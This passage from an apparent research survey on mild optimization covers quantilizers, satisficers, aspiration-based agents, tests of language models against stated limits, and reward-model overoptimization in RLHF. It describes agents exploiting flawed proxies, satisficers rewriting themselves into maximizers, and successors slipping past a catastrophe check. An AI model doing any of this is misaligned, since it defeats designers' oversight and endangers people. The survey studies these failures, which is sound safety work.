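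The limit on risk also limits the chance of success. If a share s of base plans achieves the task, the quantilizer succeeds with probability at most s/q. Suppose the authority wants a cheap new way to desalinate seawater, and only one in 2⁴⁰ of the managers' plans (about one in a trillion) would contain one. A quantilizer with 20 bits of selection would find one at most once in a million attempts. It needs about 40 bits to succeed reliably, which lowers the permitted share of missed catastrophes to one in 11 quadrillion.

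Setting q equal to s turns the rule into m ≤ R·s. With a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000, the base must contain at least 10,000 successful plans for every missed catastrophe. Weaker selection doesn't relax this requirement. If the authority used 20 bits and kept trying until it succeeded, it would need about a million attempts. The worst-case risk per attempt would be a million times lower, but the total would be about the same.

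*Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes a small version of the problem. A person and an AI can both solve Sudoku puzzles, but the AI cannot do it the way a person does. If the AI learns a base distribution by imitating the person, samples from that distribution will very rarely be correct solutions. A quantilizer using this base distribution is unlikely to solve the puzzle unless it selects very strongly, even though the AI could solve it another way.

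Finding a rare success by sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies a learner that must choose a good response from samples of a reference policy. If each sample is good with probability γ, then (1/γ)·ln(1/ε) samples are enough to include a good one with probability at least 1 − ε. For ε = 1%, that is 461 samples when γ = 1/100 and about 5 trillion when γ = 2⁻⁴⁰.

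The learner must then recognize the good response, and Hanneke and colleagues determine when finite labelled data is enough. They consider pairs of one good and one bad response. The learner can succeed only if there is a limit to the number of pairs for which every combination of answers remains possible, so that labels on some pairs eventually settle others. They assume that responses are either good or bad, and that the true reward function is among those the learner considers. Their error rate counts a useless response and a disastrous one equally, so a low ε is no substitute for a low m.

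A more capable base makes success more common. If one plan in 100 from a trained model solves the desalination problem, about 6.6 bits of optimization are enough. But the same training may also have made missed catastrophes more common, and the model is safer than the managers only if it produces fewer missed catastrophes per success.

Taylor also proposed a variant called targeted-impact quantilization, which keeps the AI's impact low only within a chosen domain and so gives up less of the benefit of maximizing. The designers would then have to know which domain contains the dangers.

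### Setting the strength from the proxy's error

Taylor's quantilizer leaves the choice of q to the designer. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) lists the open question of when an agent could instead adapt its own threshold as it interacts with its environment. One way to choose q is to measure how wrong the proxy is.

For example, suppose the scores of base plans range evenly from 0 to 100, and that doing nothing is worth 0. The plans in the top fraction q then have an average score of 100 − 50q. Suppose also that the proxy overrates base plans by at most k points on average. In the worst case, all of this error is in the plans that the quantilizer keeps, so their average true value is at least

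100 − 50q − k/q.

With k = 0.5, imitating the base guarantees 49.5 points. Keeping the top 10% guarantees 90, but keeping the top 1% guarantees only 49.5. The best choice is q = √(k/50), or 0.1 here. To make one more bit of selection worthwhile, the designer has to cut the proxy's average error to a quarter. This requirement is stricter than the rule m ≤ R·q because each further bit adds only half as many points as the one before and doubles the possible loss. Selecting with 20 bits would be the best choice only if the average error were about one 22-billionth of a point.

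Gillen's proposal extends this idea by setting the optimization strength according to a limit on the proxy's error. The designer collects examples of people doing a task well and badly, with a rating for each outcome. The system uses these to learn a range of plausible values for each plan instead of a single score. A test on held-out examples then gives a limit on how badly these ranges fit the true values, averaged over plans from the base distribution. The system chooses the mixture of plans that does best in the worst case this limit allows. In Gillen's toy examples, better information about values lowered q from 0.63 to 0.02, which raised the optimization strength from 0.7 to 5.6 bits.

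In some of these examples, the best mixture leaves out the plans with the highest scores, so it is not a quantilizer. In Taylor's setting, the designer knows only an average error, so a top-scoring plan is no more suspicious than the next one down. Gillen's ranges can differ from plan to plan. If a strange plan scores 90 but might be worth only 50, while a familiar plan scores 80 and is worth at least 75, a cautious agent should prefer the familiar one.

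With this approach, the designers don't have to think of every disaster in advance. Gillen argues that uncertainty about values is much easier to learn than the values themselves. A rule as simple as "be less certain the further a situation is from the training data" might help a lot. An AI could then work on a limited task, such as an experiment or a mathematical problem, without a full account of what people care about.

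But Gillen also writes that the method needs "very high levels of certainty about value" before it can use much optimization, and expects this to limit capabilities severely until methods for learning values improve. Developers might be tempted to bypass the method as a result. The limit on the error also contains almost no information about situations that never occur under the base distribution, and people can only label outcomes they can evaluate. Even for ordinary situations, establishing the limit takes many held-out plans because catastrophes are rare. By the table above, 10 bits of selection require 31 million held-out plans without a missed catastrophe, and each further bit doubles that number.

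### Where a trusted base comes from

Everything so far depends on the base distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted one would come from. Random actions are a poor choice because getting anything useful from them takes an enormous amount of selection. If people steer a humanoid robot by joystick and manage to make coffee half the time, a quantilizer that imitates the best quarter of their attempts should do better than they do, with only 2 bits of selection.

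A human base requires a model of what people would do, and that model makes mistakes. If it puts a one-in-a-million chance on a disastrous plan that no manager would propose, that plan counts toward m just as a real manager's would. At 20 bits of selection, the model must produce such plans at most once in 10 billion tries, even if the managers themselves are perfectly safe. A nearly perfect model of a single manager may instead predict one plan with near certainty, which leaves the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from.

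People's ordinary actions can also have disastrous consequences. Taylor showed that quantilizers do badly when actions in the base tend to have either very high or very low expected utility. Suppose one in 10,000 of the managers' plans causes a disaster that nobody foresaw, and another one in 10,000 prevents a disaster of the same size. When the managers choose, the two effects cancel out on average. But a quantilizer with q = 0.01 might keep all the plans that cause disasters and none that prevent them, which would raise the risk of causing a disaster to 1% with nothing to offset it.

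In Carey's version of the bound, if plans can be better than their scores by up to c points, and the proxy overrates base plans by k points on average, the quantilizer's guaranteed value falls by a further c·(1 − q)/q. With c = 1 and q = 0.01, the quantilizer can lose 99 points even if the scores are right on average (k = 0). This happens if 99% of plans are 1 point better than their scores, 1% are 99 points worse, and the quantilizer keeps exactly that 1%.

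A catastrophe boundary helps here only if it correctly classifies the harmful plans. A designer might instead limit the base to plans with short, well-understood effects, though this also removes many of the plans that make an AI useful. The bound does cover indirect dangers that are rare in the base, such as a plan to build a maximizer.

### Many decisions in a row

Taylor also found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The simplest reason is that small risks add up. If the water authority's AI makes 1,000 decisions a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 9.5%. To keep the yearly risk at 1 in 10,000, the boundary would have to be about 1,000 times as accurate.

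Expected harm can be much greater when it comes from a combination of decisions. Suppose the AI makes two decisions and uses q = 1/8 for each. Pairs in which both choices are in the top eighth make up only 1/64 of the base, so if all the harm lies in those pairs, the expected harm can be 64 times that of the base. If the AI instead ranked whole pairs and kept the top eighth, the expected harm could be at most eight times that of the base. With ten decisions, the factor can reach about a billion for separate choices but is still at most eight for a single choice among complete plans.

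An extreme case is a trading AI that buys or sells one share every minute, where both are equally likely under the base. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and, after a million trades, runs the record as a program. If the AI's trades encoded a harmful program, no single trade would be more than twice as likely as it is under the base, but the base would produce that exact sequence with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000. The plan to raise water prices by 5% a year for forty years is a less extreme example.

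If each decision causes its own harm and the harms add up, quantilizing each decision separately is acceptable, because the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the base distribution's total. Designers would have to know that no dangerous combinations of decisions exist, which is again knowledge about catastrophes.

Designers can instead apply the quantilizer to complete plans. An AI has to react to events, so it cannot fix every action years in advance. Gillen suggests choosing the actions one at a time, with probabilities that depend on the earlier choices, so that the whole sequence has the right distribution. This requires a way to split the distribution over plans into individual choices. Gillen concedes that an exact split may be hard to find and hopes that an approximate one will be enough, but has not proved that it would be.

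Demski considers a design in which repetition might improve safety. A quantilizer chooses a question-answering system, which helps supply the base distribution and the utility function for the next round. Each round adds risk, so the simple bound eventually guarantees nothing, but each round might produce a system that is better at detecting catastrophes. If the first round had a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later round had a tenth of the previous risk, the total would never exceed about 1.1 in 10,000. Demski doesn't see how to show that the risk would fall this fast. He also suspects that a random choice of system is too dangerous a starting point. For every system with the intended values, there may be many with equally coherent but wrong values, so the share of catastrophic systems could be larger than the fraction q needed to find a good one.

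### Carey's tests

Carey divides an agent's true reward into an explicit part, which the designer writes down, and an implicit part, which the designer only demonstrates. The best strategy depends on how much the implicit part can vary.

If plans can be worse than their scores without limit, but better only by a limited amount, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. This is the natural model for catastrophes that the score misses. If plans can be better than their scores without limit, but worse only by a limited amount, either pure optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee, depending on the numbers. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee. Any other strategy makes some actions more likely than people do and others less likely, and an adversary can make the first kind terrible and the second kind wonderful.

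Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks, with an explicit reward that was deliberately misleading in each:

- In Mountain Car, the agent should drive a car to a finish line as quickly as possible, but its explicit reward is how far right the car is.
- In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot should move forward without falling, but its explicit reward is how far it leans forward.
- In Video Pinball, the explicit reward is the game's own score, and the designer also wants the agent not to trap the ball between two bumpers, where it earns points indefinitely.

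In each task, Carey trained one agent to maximize the explicit reward and others to imitate either all the human demonstrations or only those with the highest explicit reward. The maximizers all exploited the error. The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball.

The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. The claim in the paper's abstract that quantilization outperformed the baselines on these tasks is therefore fully true only for the maximizers. The theory was also a poor predictor of the results. The quantilizer had a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the only task where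 the implicit reward had an upper limit, yet it did somewhat worse than imitation there.

The agents in these tests were only approximate quantilizers. They learned from samples of the base distribution and copied them imperfectly, so the limit of p(a)/q did not strictly apply. Selection also left little data, since the top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is only about four games. Even q = 0.01 is only 6.6 bits of optimization, far below the strength at which the rule m ≤ R·q becomes hard to satisfy.

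Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) lists the conditions under which quantilizing would be a good choice for a real task. Doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator must be enough. People must convey everything important through either the utility function or their demonstrations. The AI must not reduce the frequency of large benefits that nobody has noticed, and the best common actions must score far enough above the average to justify departing from imitation. Carey thought experiments would be needed to find out whether any important task meets these conditions. LessWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference entry last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

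## Satisficing and whether optimization stays mild

A quantilizer's guarantee holds only while the agent keeps picking at random from its top fraction of options. If it later searches harder, or builds another system that does, a boundary precise enough for the original agent may no longer suffice. The same problem affects satisficers, agents that accept any option whose expected score passes a set threshold. People use the name for several designs that behave very differently, so satisficing is a less simple way to keep optimization mild than it looks.

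### Three ways to ask for one pink car

Suppose the designers of Yudkowsky's car-painting AI cap its goal by giving it a utility of 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car then adds no utility, but the AI can never be certain that the first car is pink. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink. *Mild optimization* points out that a plan with a probability of 0.9999 therefore ranks above one with 0.999. If each car it paints has an independent 1% chance of not ending up pink, painting one car gives a probability of 0.99, two give 0.9999 and three give 0.999999. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so the AI keeps painting if its utility function doesn't penalize using paint.

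The water authority would have the same trouble if it gave full marks for any saving of at least 20%. Suppose the weather shifts the result with a standard deviation of 2 points. A plan that aims at exactly 20% succeeds half the time, one that aims at 25% succeeds 99.4% of the time, and one that aims at 30% fails about three times in ten million. A plan that aims at 60% is even more likely to succeed, and one that leaves the region without inhabitants is certain to meet the target.

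Penalizing the AI for using resources would stop this. If each car reduced its utility by 0.001, the AI would stop at two. But the designers would have to set a penalty for everything the AI might use up or damage, and the AI would minimize the total penalty as hard as it maximizes the goal. *Mild optimization* warns that an agent that minimizes its impact as far as possible would tend to break any impact measure with even a subtle flaw.

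A threshold on the expected score, by contrast, permits extreme plans without requiring them. Suppose the AI may carry out any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95. Painting one car gives 0.99, so it may paint the car and stop. It may also turn galaxies into pink cars, which gives 0.99999999. Something else has to determine which acceptable plan it carries out. If the AI takes the first one it thinks of, the outcome depends on the order in which plans occur to it. If it takes the quickest one, it is maximizing speed, as a commenter noted in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Armstrong, 2011).

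Another commenter pointed out that a gamble can meet a threshold set on an average. An agent that needs an expected nine paperclips would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. Similarly, a water plan that has a one-in-five chance of emptying the region and otherwise has no effect has an expected saving of 20%.

The designers could also have the AI choose at random among the acceptable plans. If it draws from the base distribution, it is a quantilizer whose q is the share of base plans that pass the threshold, so the threshold the designers set determines the optimization strength. If half of the managers' plans save at least 20%, the draw applies only one bit of selection. If the authority demands 60% and only one plan in a million saves that much, the draw applies about 20 bits, and the boundary has to be as precise as for any other quantilizer of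 that strength. Drawing evenly from every plan the AI could write down might be much worse, because sensible plans could be a tiny part of that set.

Demanding targets can also change how an agent explores. The economist Herbert Simon used *satisficing* for behavior that aims for an aspiration level instead of an optimum. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) models this with a learning rule that multiplies each action's share of past trials by its surplus or shortfall against that level. Suppose the authority aspires to save 20%. Over ten years it chose leak repairs eight times, for an average saving of 15%, and a new pricing scheme twice, for an average of 12%. Repairs score 0.8 × (−5) = −4 and pricing scores 0.2 × (−8) = −1.6, so the rule selects pricing, although it is less familiar and has saved less so far. With an aspiration of 10%, the scores are 4 and 0.4, and the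 rule selects repairs. Under this rule, an agent with an unreachable target keeps moving away from familiar plans, where a boundary is most reliable.

### How a satisficer becomes a maximizer

Armstrong considers a satisficer with a threshold on its expected score U and the ability to rewrite its own code. A maximizer of U always makes the decision with the highest expected U, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one. Unless others punish the agent for being a maximizer, therefore,

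E[U | a maximizer of U exists] ≥ E[U | a satisficer of U exists].

Suppose the satisficer has found a complicated strategy that passes its threshold. It could carry out the strategy itself, or it could turn itself into a maximizer. Becoming a maximizer also passes the threshold, because a maximizer can use the same strategy or a better one. If changing itself is simple, that may be the easier option. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers can write very good rules against such changes.

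The argument shows only that the agent would accept the change, which is a weaker claim than the "want" in the title. Several commenters objected that a satisficer whose expected score is already high enough has no reason to change anything. Armstrong replied that becoming a maximizer would meet the threshold by itself, while staying a satisficer might not.

A commenter then constructed a case where it isn't. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she refuses those, she gets ten. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect exactly nine. She therefore becomes a maximizer, because that is the only way to meet her target.

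Sally would not have to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance, because she could commit to refusing the nine. A maximizer would do the same. She has no other way to meet her target, since nine is the best average anyone can get in this game. With a target of 8.5, she could stay as she is. A modest target therefore removes the need to maximize, but maximizing is still an acceptable plan.

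An agent that cannot change its own code might build a maximizer to do the work. One commenter saw this as the actual problem, because the maximizer may keep gathering resources after the satisficer has reached its target. Armstrong also discussed a stricter rule, under which the expected score must never fall below the threshold after reaching it. An agent with that rule could blind itself or switch itself off once it reached the threshold, since its estimate can't fall without new information.

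*Mild optimization* describes the underlying weakness as a lack of *reflective stability*. A satisficer is reflectively consistent, meaning that it approves of its own way of choosing on reflection. But it also approves of other ways, including maximizing, so nothing stops it from switching. Self-modification is the most dramatic way this could happen, but a satisficer could also start maximizing in its ordinary thinking, because at many steps taking the top-ranked option is as easy to program as taking a random good one. A ban on creating optimizers would have to separate harmless ones from dangerous ones, since even a thermostat forces part of the world toward a particular state.

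Limiting the agent's effort doesn't solve this either, because building another AI to do the work takes only a bounded amount of effort. The entry compares such an agent to a very intelligent person who does this out of laziness. It suggests that a proper measure of mildness should count the optimization done by anything the agent creates. A mild agent could then build only helpers as mild as itself, but nobody has produced such a measure.

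### What a lapse does to the boundary

Under the rule for missed catastrophes, m ≤ R·q, the boundary must be far more accurate if optimization does not stay mild. Suppose half of the base plans pass the authority's threshold and the AI draws one of them at random. For a tolerated risk of 1 in 10,000, the boundary can miss at most one base plan in 20,000. If the AI hands the task to a successor that applies 20 bits of selection to the same base, the boundary can miss at most one in 10 billion. Designers who cannot rule out the successor have to build the boundary for it, so starting with a mild agent does not reduce the value knowledge they need.

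They might instead try to make a lapse unlikely. Let c be its probability, and suppose that one base plan in a million is a missed catastrophe. The mild agent's risk is then at most two in a million, while the successor could cause a catastrophe with certainty in the worst case. The total risk is at most

(1 − c) × 0.000002 + c.

With c at 1%, this is about 1%, nearly all of it from the lapse. To stay within 1 in 10,000 without improving the boundary, the designers have to reduce c to below about 1 in 10,000.

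An obvious way to do this is to add "build or become a maximizer" to the list of forbidden outcomes. Armstrong called coding such a rule "very tricky", and the rule is open to the same nearest-unblocked strategies as every other rule on the list. If the design enforces the list by giving forbidden outcomes the lowest score, a helper that maximizes the score inherits the list, though it will search harder for gaps. But if the list is enforced by a separate check on the first agent's plans, it may not constrain the helper at all.

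### Are quantilizers more stable?

A satisficer treats a plan to build a maximizer like any other acceptable plan. According to *Mild optimization*, a quantilizer doesn't, and this is the most important idea in its design. A quantilizer aims for a range of good outcomes, whereas a maximizer would narrow the future down to a single improbable one. If one in a billion plans in the base distribution would create a maximizer, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one in 10 million chance of picking such a plan.

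The selection rule protects against such plans only if they are rare in the base. A plan that creates a maximizer of the score will tend to score well, so it will probably be in the top fraction. Such plans may also be fairly common, since engineers often give hard problems to optimization software. If one in a million of the managers' plans did this with a dangerously strong program, the chance of choosing such a plan at q = 0.01 could be as high as 1 in 10,000 per decision. The change may also be permanent, since the new maximizer could make all later decisions.

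Opinions differ on how much stability this provides. *Mild optimization* describes possible "incremental progress" but notes a drawback, which is that a quantilizer would tend to stop short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable as things stand. Demski is more doubtful about stability when quantilizers select their own successors. The two views are compatible if the base distribution rarely produces powerful successors, but they conflict when the task is to build one.

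### A target range instead of a score

A group that includes Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research works on agents that have no score to maximize. In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) give the agent several measurements and a set of acceptable values for their expected totals, called an *aspiration*. For example, an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each allows every combination of apples, oranges and total cost that meets those conditions. The agent never adds the measurements up into a single number, and more of any of them is not automatically better.

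The agent meets the aspiration by passing it along from one step to the next. With a single measurement, the aspiration is an interval. Suppose the authority wants an expected total saving of 18–22%. For each available action, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected total it could still achieve afterward. Raising prices might leave 5–15% within reach, and a large repair program 20–40%. Neither interval contains the whole target, so the agent shifts a copy of the target just far enough to fit inside each one. This gives 11–15% for prices and 20–24% for repairs. It then picks prices with probability 2/9 and repairs with probability 7/9, so that the weighted average of the two copies is 18–22%.

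Suppose the agent picks repairs. The middle of its new interval is 22%, one tenth of the way from 20% to 40%. The next year is equally likely to be wet, which would leave totals of 10–30% within reach, or dry, which would leave 30–50%. The agent again aims one tenth of the way up, at 12% after a wet year and 32% after a dry one, so its average target is still 22%. It repeats these two operations until the end of the task.

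The agent can also shrink the copies. If it shrank them to single points, at 15% for prices and 20% for repairs, it could pick prices with a probability of up to 40% and still expect at least 18%. Narrower intervals give the agent more freedom in its current choice but less in later ones. When there are several measurements, the algorithm builds the reachable sets from reference policies, using one more policy than there are measurements. Dima and colleagues prove that the expected totals end up in the aspiration set if the agent's model is correct and the set was reachable at the start.

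Only the average is guaranteed to be in the range. In the example, the agent aims at 32% after a dry year. The gamble with a one-in-five chance of emptying the region also averages 20%, so it fulfills this aspiration. The designers can rule it out by also measuring the probability of an event and requiring, for instance, that the region have at most a one-in-a-million chance of losing its inhabitants. But they have to think of the event first, so this is a catastrophe boundary and has the same gaps as any other.

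The agent can use safety criteria to choose among the actions that the aspiration allows. One criterion is to prefer actions that make the total less variable, which would count against the gamble. Another is to keep *disordering potential* low. This is the highest entropy, or unpredictability, of future events that the agent could produce from a given state. If the agent has one step left and can choose between two certain results, the potential is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With 1,000 such results, it is 6.9 nats. An agent that keeps this number low avoids positions in which a malfunction could do a lot of damage, such as having control of every valve in the region. A third criterion is to stay close to a default policy, perhaps one learned by watching people.

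Dima and colleagues advise against minimizing any of these measures, because that would bring back the problems of maximization. They suggest combining the measures into a penalty and making actions with a higher penalty less likely. The remaining randomness also helps, because a randomly chosen acceptable action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

A target range removes one of Armstrong's routes. A successor that maximized water savings would overshoot 22%, so creating it would not fulfill the aspiration. But creating a successor that maximized the probability of savings between 18% and 22% would fulfill it, and that successor could take measures as extreme as those of the AI with the capped goal. The proof covers an agent that keeps running the same algorithm, in a finite world that it models correctly.

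### Do language models stop at the right amount?

Current AI agents are often language models, and designers usually tell them in words how much is enough. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, would respect such limits over time. At each of 100 steps, the model saw the state of a simple simulation, along with its earlier actions and rewards, and answered with one or two whole numbers. Each model did ten runs of each of four tasks:

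- harvest a resource that regrows faster when more of it is left
- keep one quantity near a target while it fluctuates at random
- keep two independent quantities near their targets
- divide ten units per step between two goals, each with diminishing returns

In all four, the best-scoring behavior was also the desired behavior. In the tasks with targets, a model earned 1 point for each unit it consumed but lost 10 points per step for each unit of deviation when a quantity was more than 10 units off target.

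Both models mostly succeeded with one quantity. With two, they often did well for dozens of steps and then drove one quantity far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini raised its consumption by about five units at a time until it was consuming 325 units in a step. By then the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. In that step, the model earned 325 points for consumption and lost about 110,000 for the excess.

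The task with diminishing returns produced a similar collapse. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku started by dividing its ten units fairly evenly between the two goals, but from step 11 on it gave all ten to the same one. By the last step the totals were 1,076 and 154. In that step the model gained about 0.9 points and lost 460 to imbalance penalties. A hint in the instructions that balance is beneficial improved results, but some runs still failed.

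The harvesting task did not show a general drive to maximize. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, while GPT-4o mini often took too little. In one run the stock had reached its maximum of 20, enough to harvest five units at every step, but the model kept cycling through harvests of two, three and four.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no overall failure rate, so it is unclear how often the models drifted. They describe the failures as systematic but say some runs went well to the end. In *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern, because the drift starts at a different step in each run and may affect either goal. They also report that a model seldom recovers once it has flipped.

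These runs are weak evidence about strong optimization. A model that maximized its reward would have stopped at the target, so the failures cannot come from a search that was too good at finding high scores. Both models also date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have copied their own recent answers. Consumption of 310, 315, 320 and 325 units looks like a continued number pattern. They also suggest that training may favor pushing a single quantity upward by default. The instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" may have encouraged this. Still, the tests show that an agent can understand a limit, respect it for forty steps and then abandon it, which a short test would have missed.

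### Values that guide the search

The designs above all treat values as a score that the agent applies to finished plans. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that this picture creates much of the problem. In Turner's account, a value is an influence on what an agent thinks of and decides. A person who values candy has thousands of small habits of thought that lead toward it in particular situations. If some of these habits disappeared or changed a little, the person would still value candy. The person's mind may also have no part that grades every possible plan by how much candy it yields, in which case a search would have nothing to exploit.

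Turner illustrates this with a mother whose child neglects school. She could make the child care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. A child who cares about her judgment has a reason to look for plans that fool her, so she would have to correctly judge every plan the child could imagine. A child who cares about working hard has no such reason, because fooling her gets no work done.

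If an agent that can reason about its own thinking foresees that rating a trillion plans and taking the top one will probably select an error, it has a reason to plan differently. Part of Turner's evidence is a personal example. Turner cares about a brother, surely imperfectly, but does not expect to ruin the brother's life after becoming far more intelligent, because Turner would refuse any change that would foreseeably end this care. If every imperfection in an agent's values led to disaster under enough optimization, this one should too.

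If Turner is right, such an agent would have a reason to turn down a dangerous successor, which a satisficer lacks. Its values would still have to be roughly right. Turner agrees that a superintelligent agent that cared about paperclips and not about people would be deadly.

The usual reply is that Turner describes weaker optimization than a highly capable planner would apply. Turner wrote a version of this reply for an imagined Yudkowsky, who says that people don't search hard enough to run into the worst forms of Goodhart's curse. Turner finds this unsatisfying without an account of what counts as a powerful search. Bits of selection give a rough measure of a search's power. Choosing the best of three research projects, one of Turner's examples, takes at most 1.6 bits, and a bad mood while judging one of them does little harm. Finding the desalination method that appears in one in a trillion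 of the managers' plans takes about 40 bits.

Turner's agent would think its way to the method rather than sift through a trillion plans, so good plans would be common among those it considers and it would need little selection. The risk then depends on how many of the plans it considers are missed catastrophes, and its own values largely determine that. Those values may mislead it in situations unlike any in which they formed. Reflection helps only with errors the agent can recognize using those same values. An AI that learned to care about households having water, but not about whether there are households, could study at length the plan that empties the region and find nothing wrong with it.

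## Staying close to a reference policy, with measurements from learned rewards

Language model developers already use a kind of mild optimization. They train a model to score well on a learned proxy but limit how far it can move from a reference policy, usually the same model before this stage of training. Researchers have varied both the limit and the amount of preference data, so they can measure how optimization strength and value knowledge are related in this setting.

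### A gold model in place of people

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of the reference policy's responses and then optimize the policy for the reward model's score. They can optimize with best-of-n or with reinforcement learning, which gradually adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. They either set a budget for the KL divergence from the reference policy or subtract a multiple of the divergence from the score.

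To judge the result by people's own standards, the developers would have to ask people again for every budget and reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large reward model, the *gold* model, in place of people. The gold model labels the comparisons, a smaller proxy learns from the labels, and the gold model then scores the optimized policy's responses. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), researchers usually make the gold model much larger than the proxy because real human preferences are also too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

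Gao and colleagues' gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses by proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. The gold model is therefore a flawed judge too. Results from a single prompt are also noisy, and averages over many prompts are much smoother.

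### The overoptimization curves

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let the reference policy's average gold score be zero. Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score R follows

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

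A designer would want to know where the gold score peaks, where the policy becomes worse than the reference policy, and where the outcome becomes catastrophic. The formulas give the first two. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero, the reference policy's score, at twice that distance. This is four times the KL of the peak, since KL is the square of d. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. The third threshold can't be calculated from these formulas because they describe an average.

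Larger reward models delay the peak. With reinforcement learning, α was the same for all reward model sizes, while β fell smoothly as size grew. A modest fall in β can move the peak a long way. With α = 1, for example, lowering β from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from 7.4 to 55 nats and raises the highest gold score from 1.4 to 2.5.

More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of all sizes did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons did not change the gold score, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. If this holds more widely, a developer could use that error to summarize much of a proxy's value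 knowledge.

Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the more capable policy did not need a better proxy. The larger policy gained less from optimization because it started from a higher level, but both peaked at almost the same KL, and the difference between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

A KL budget that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Reinforcement learning reached the same proxy score as best-of-n at a much higher KL divergence. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a lot and add little divergence. In these experiments, a KL penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had no higher gold scores than policies trained without it, though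 Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise would never make the gold score fall. For example, a reward model may have learned from ordinary responses that longer answers are better, and it will keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Collecting new comparisons during training should delay the decline. If developers split a run into k equal rounds and train a new reward model before each one, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an additional gain of βd ln k. The peak then occurs at k times the original d, so ten rounds would allow a hundred times the KL before the decline begins. Gao and colleagues derived this gain by assuming that α and β stay the same in each round, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become very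 short.

This rise and fall also occurs in other set-ups. In course slides on RLHF, Lambert describes it as the recurring pattern of training runs, in which the training reward keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar curve for methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

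The models that Gao and colleagues tested were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. Gao and colleagues expect that future systems may be able to, and they advise caution in extrapolating the curves to such systems. The experiments also leave out any difference between the labels and what people want.

### How the budget should grow with data

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues derived one from a simple model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response suitable with probability p, which also determines how often a comparison made for one prompt is useful for another. The policy sees M comparisons and the set of suitable responses, and it may use a KL budget of K nats. Its average gain over the reference policy is then at most

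σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms in the minimum come from two limits. The first is the budget: with K nats, no policy can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity by more than σ√(2K), even with a perfect proxy. The second is the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt, and the policy has no information about responses that never appeared in a comparison. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is on average at most σ√(2 ln N) above the mean, and here N is about 2pM.

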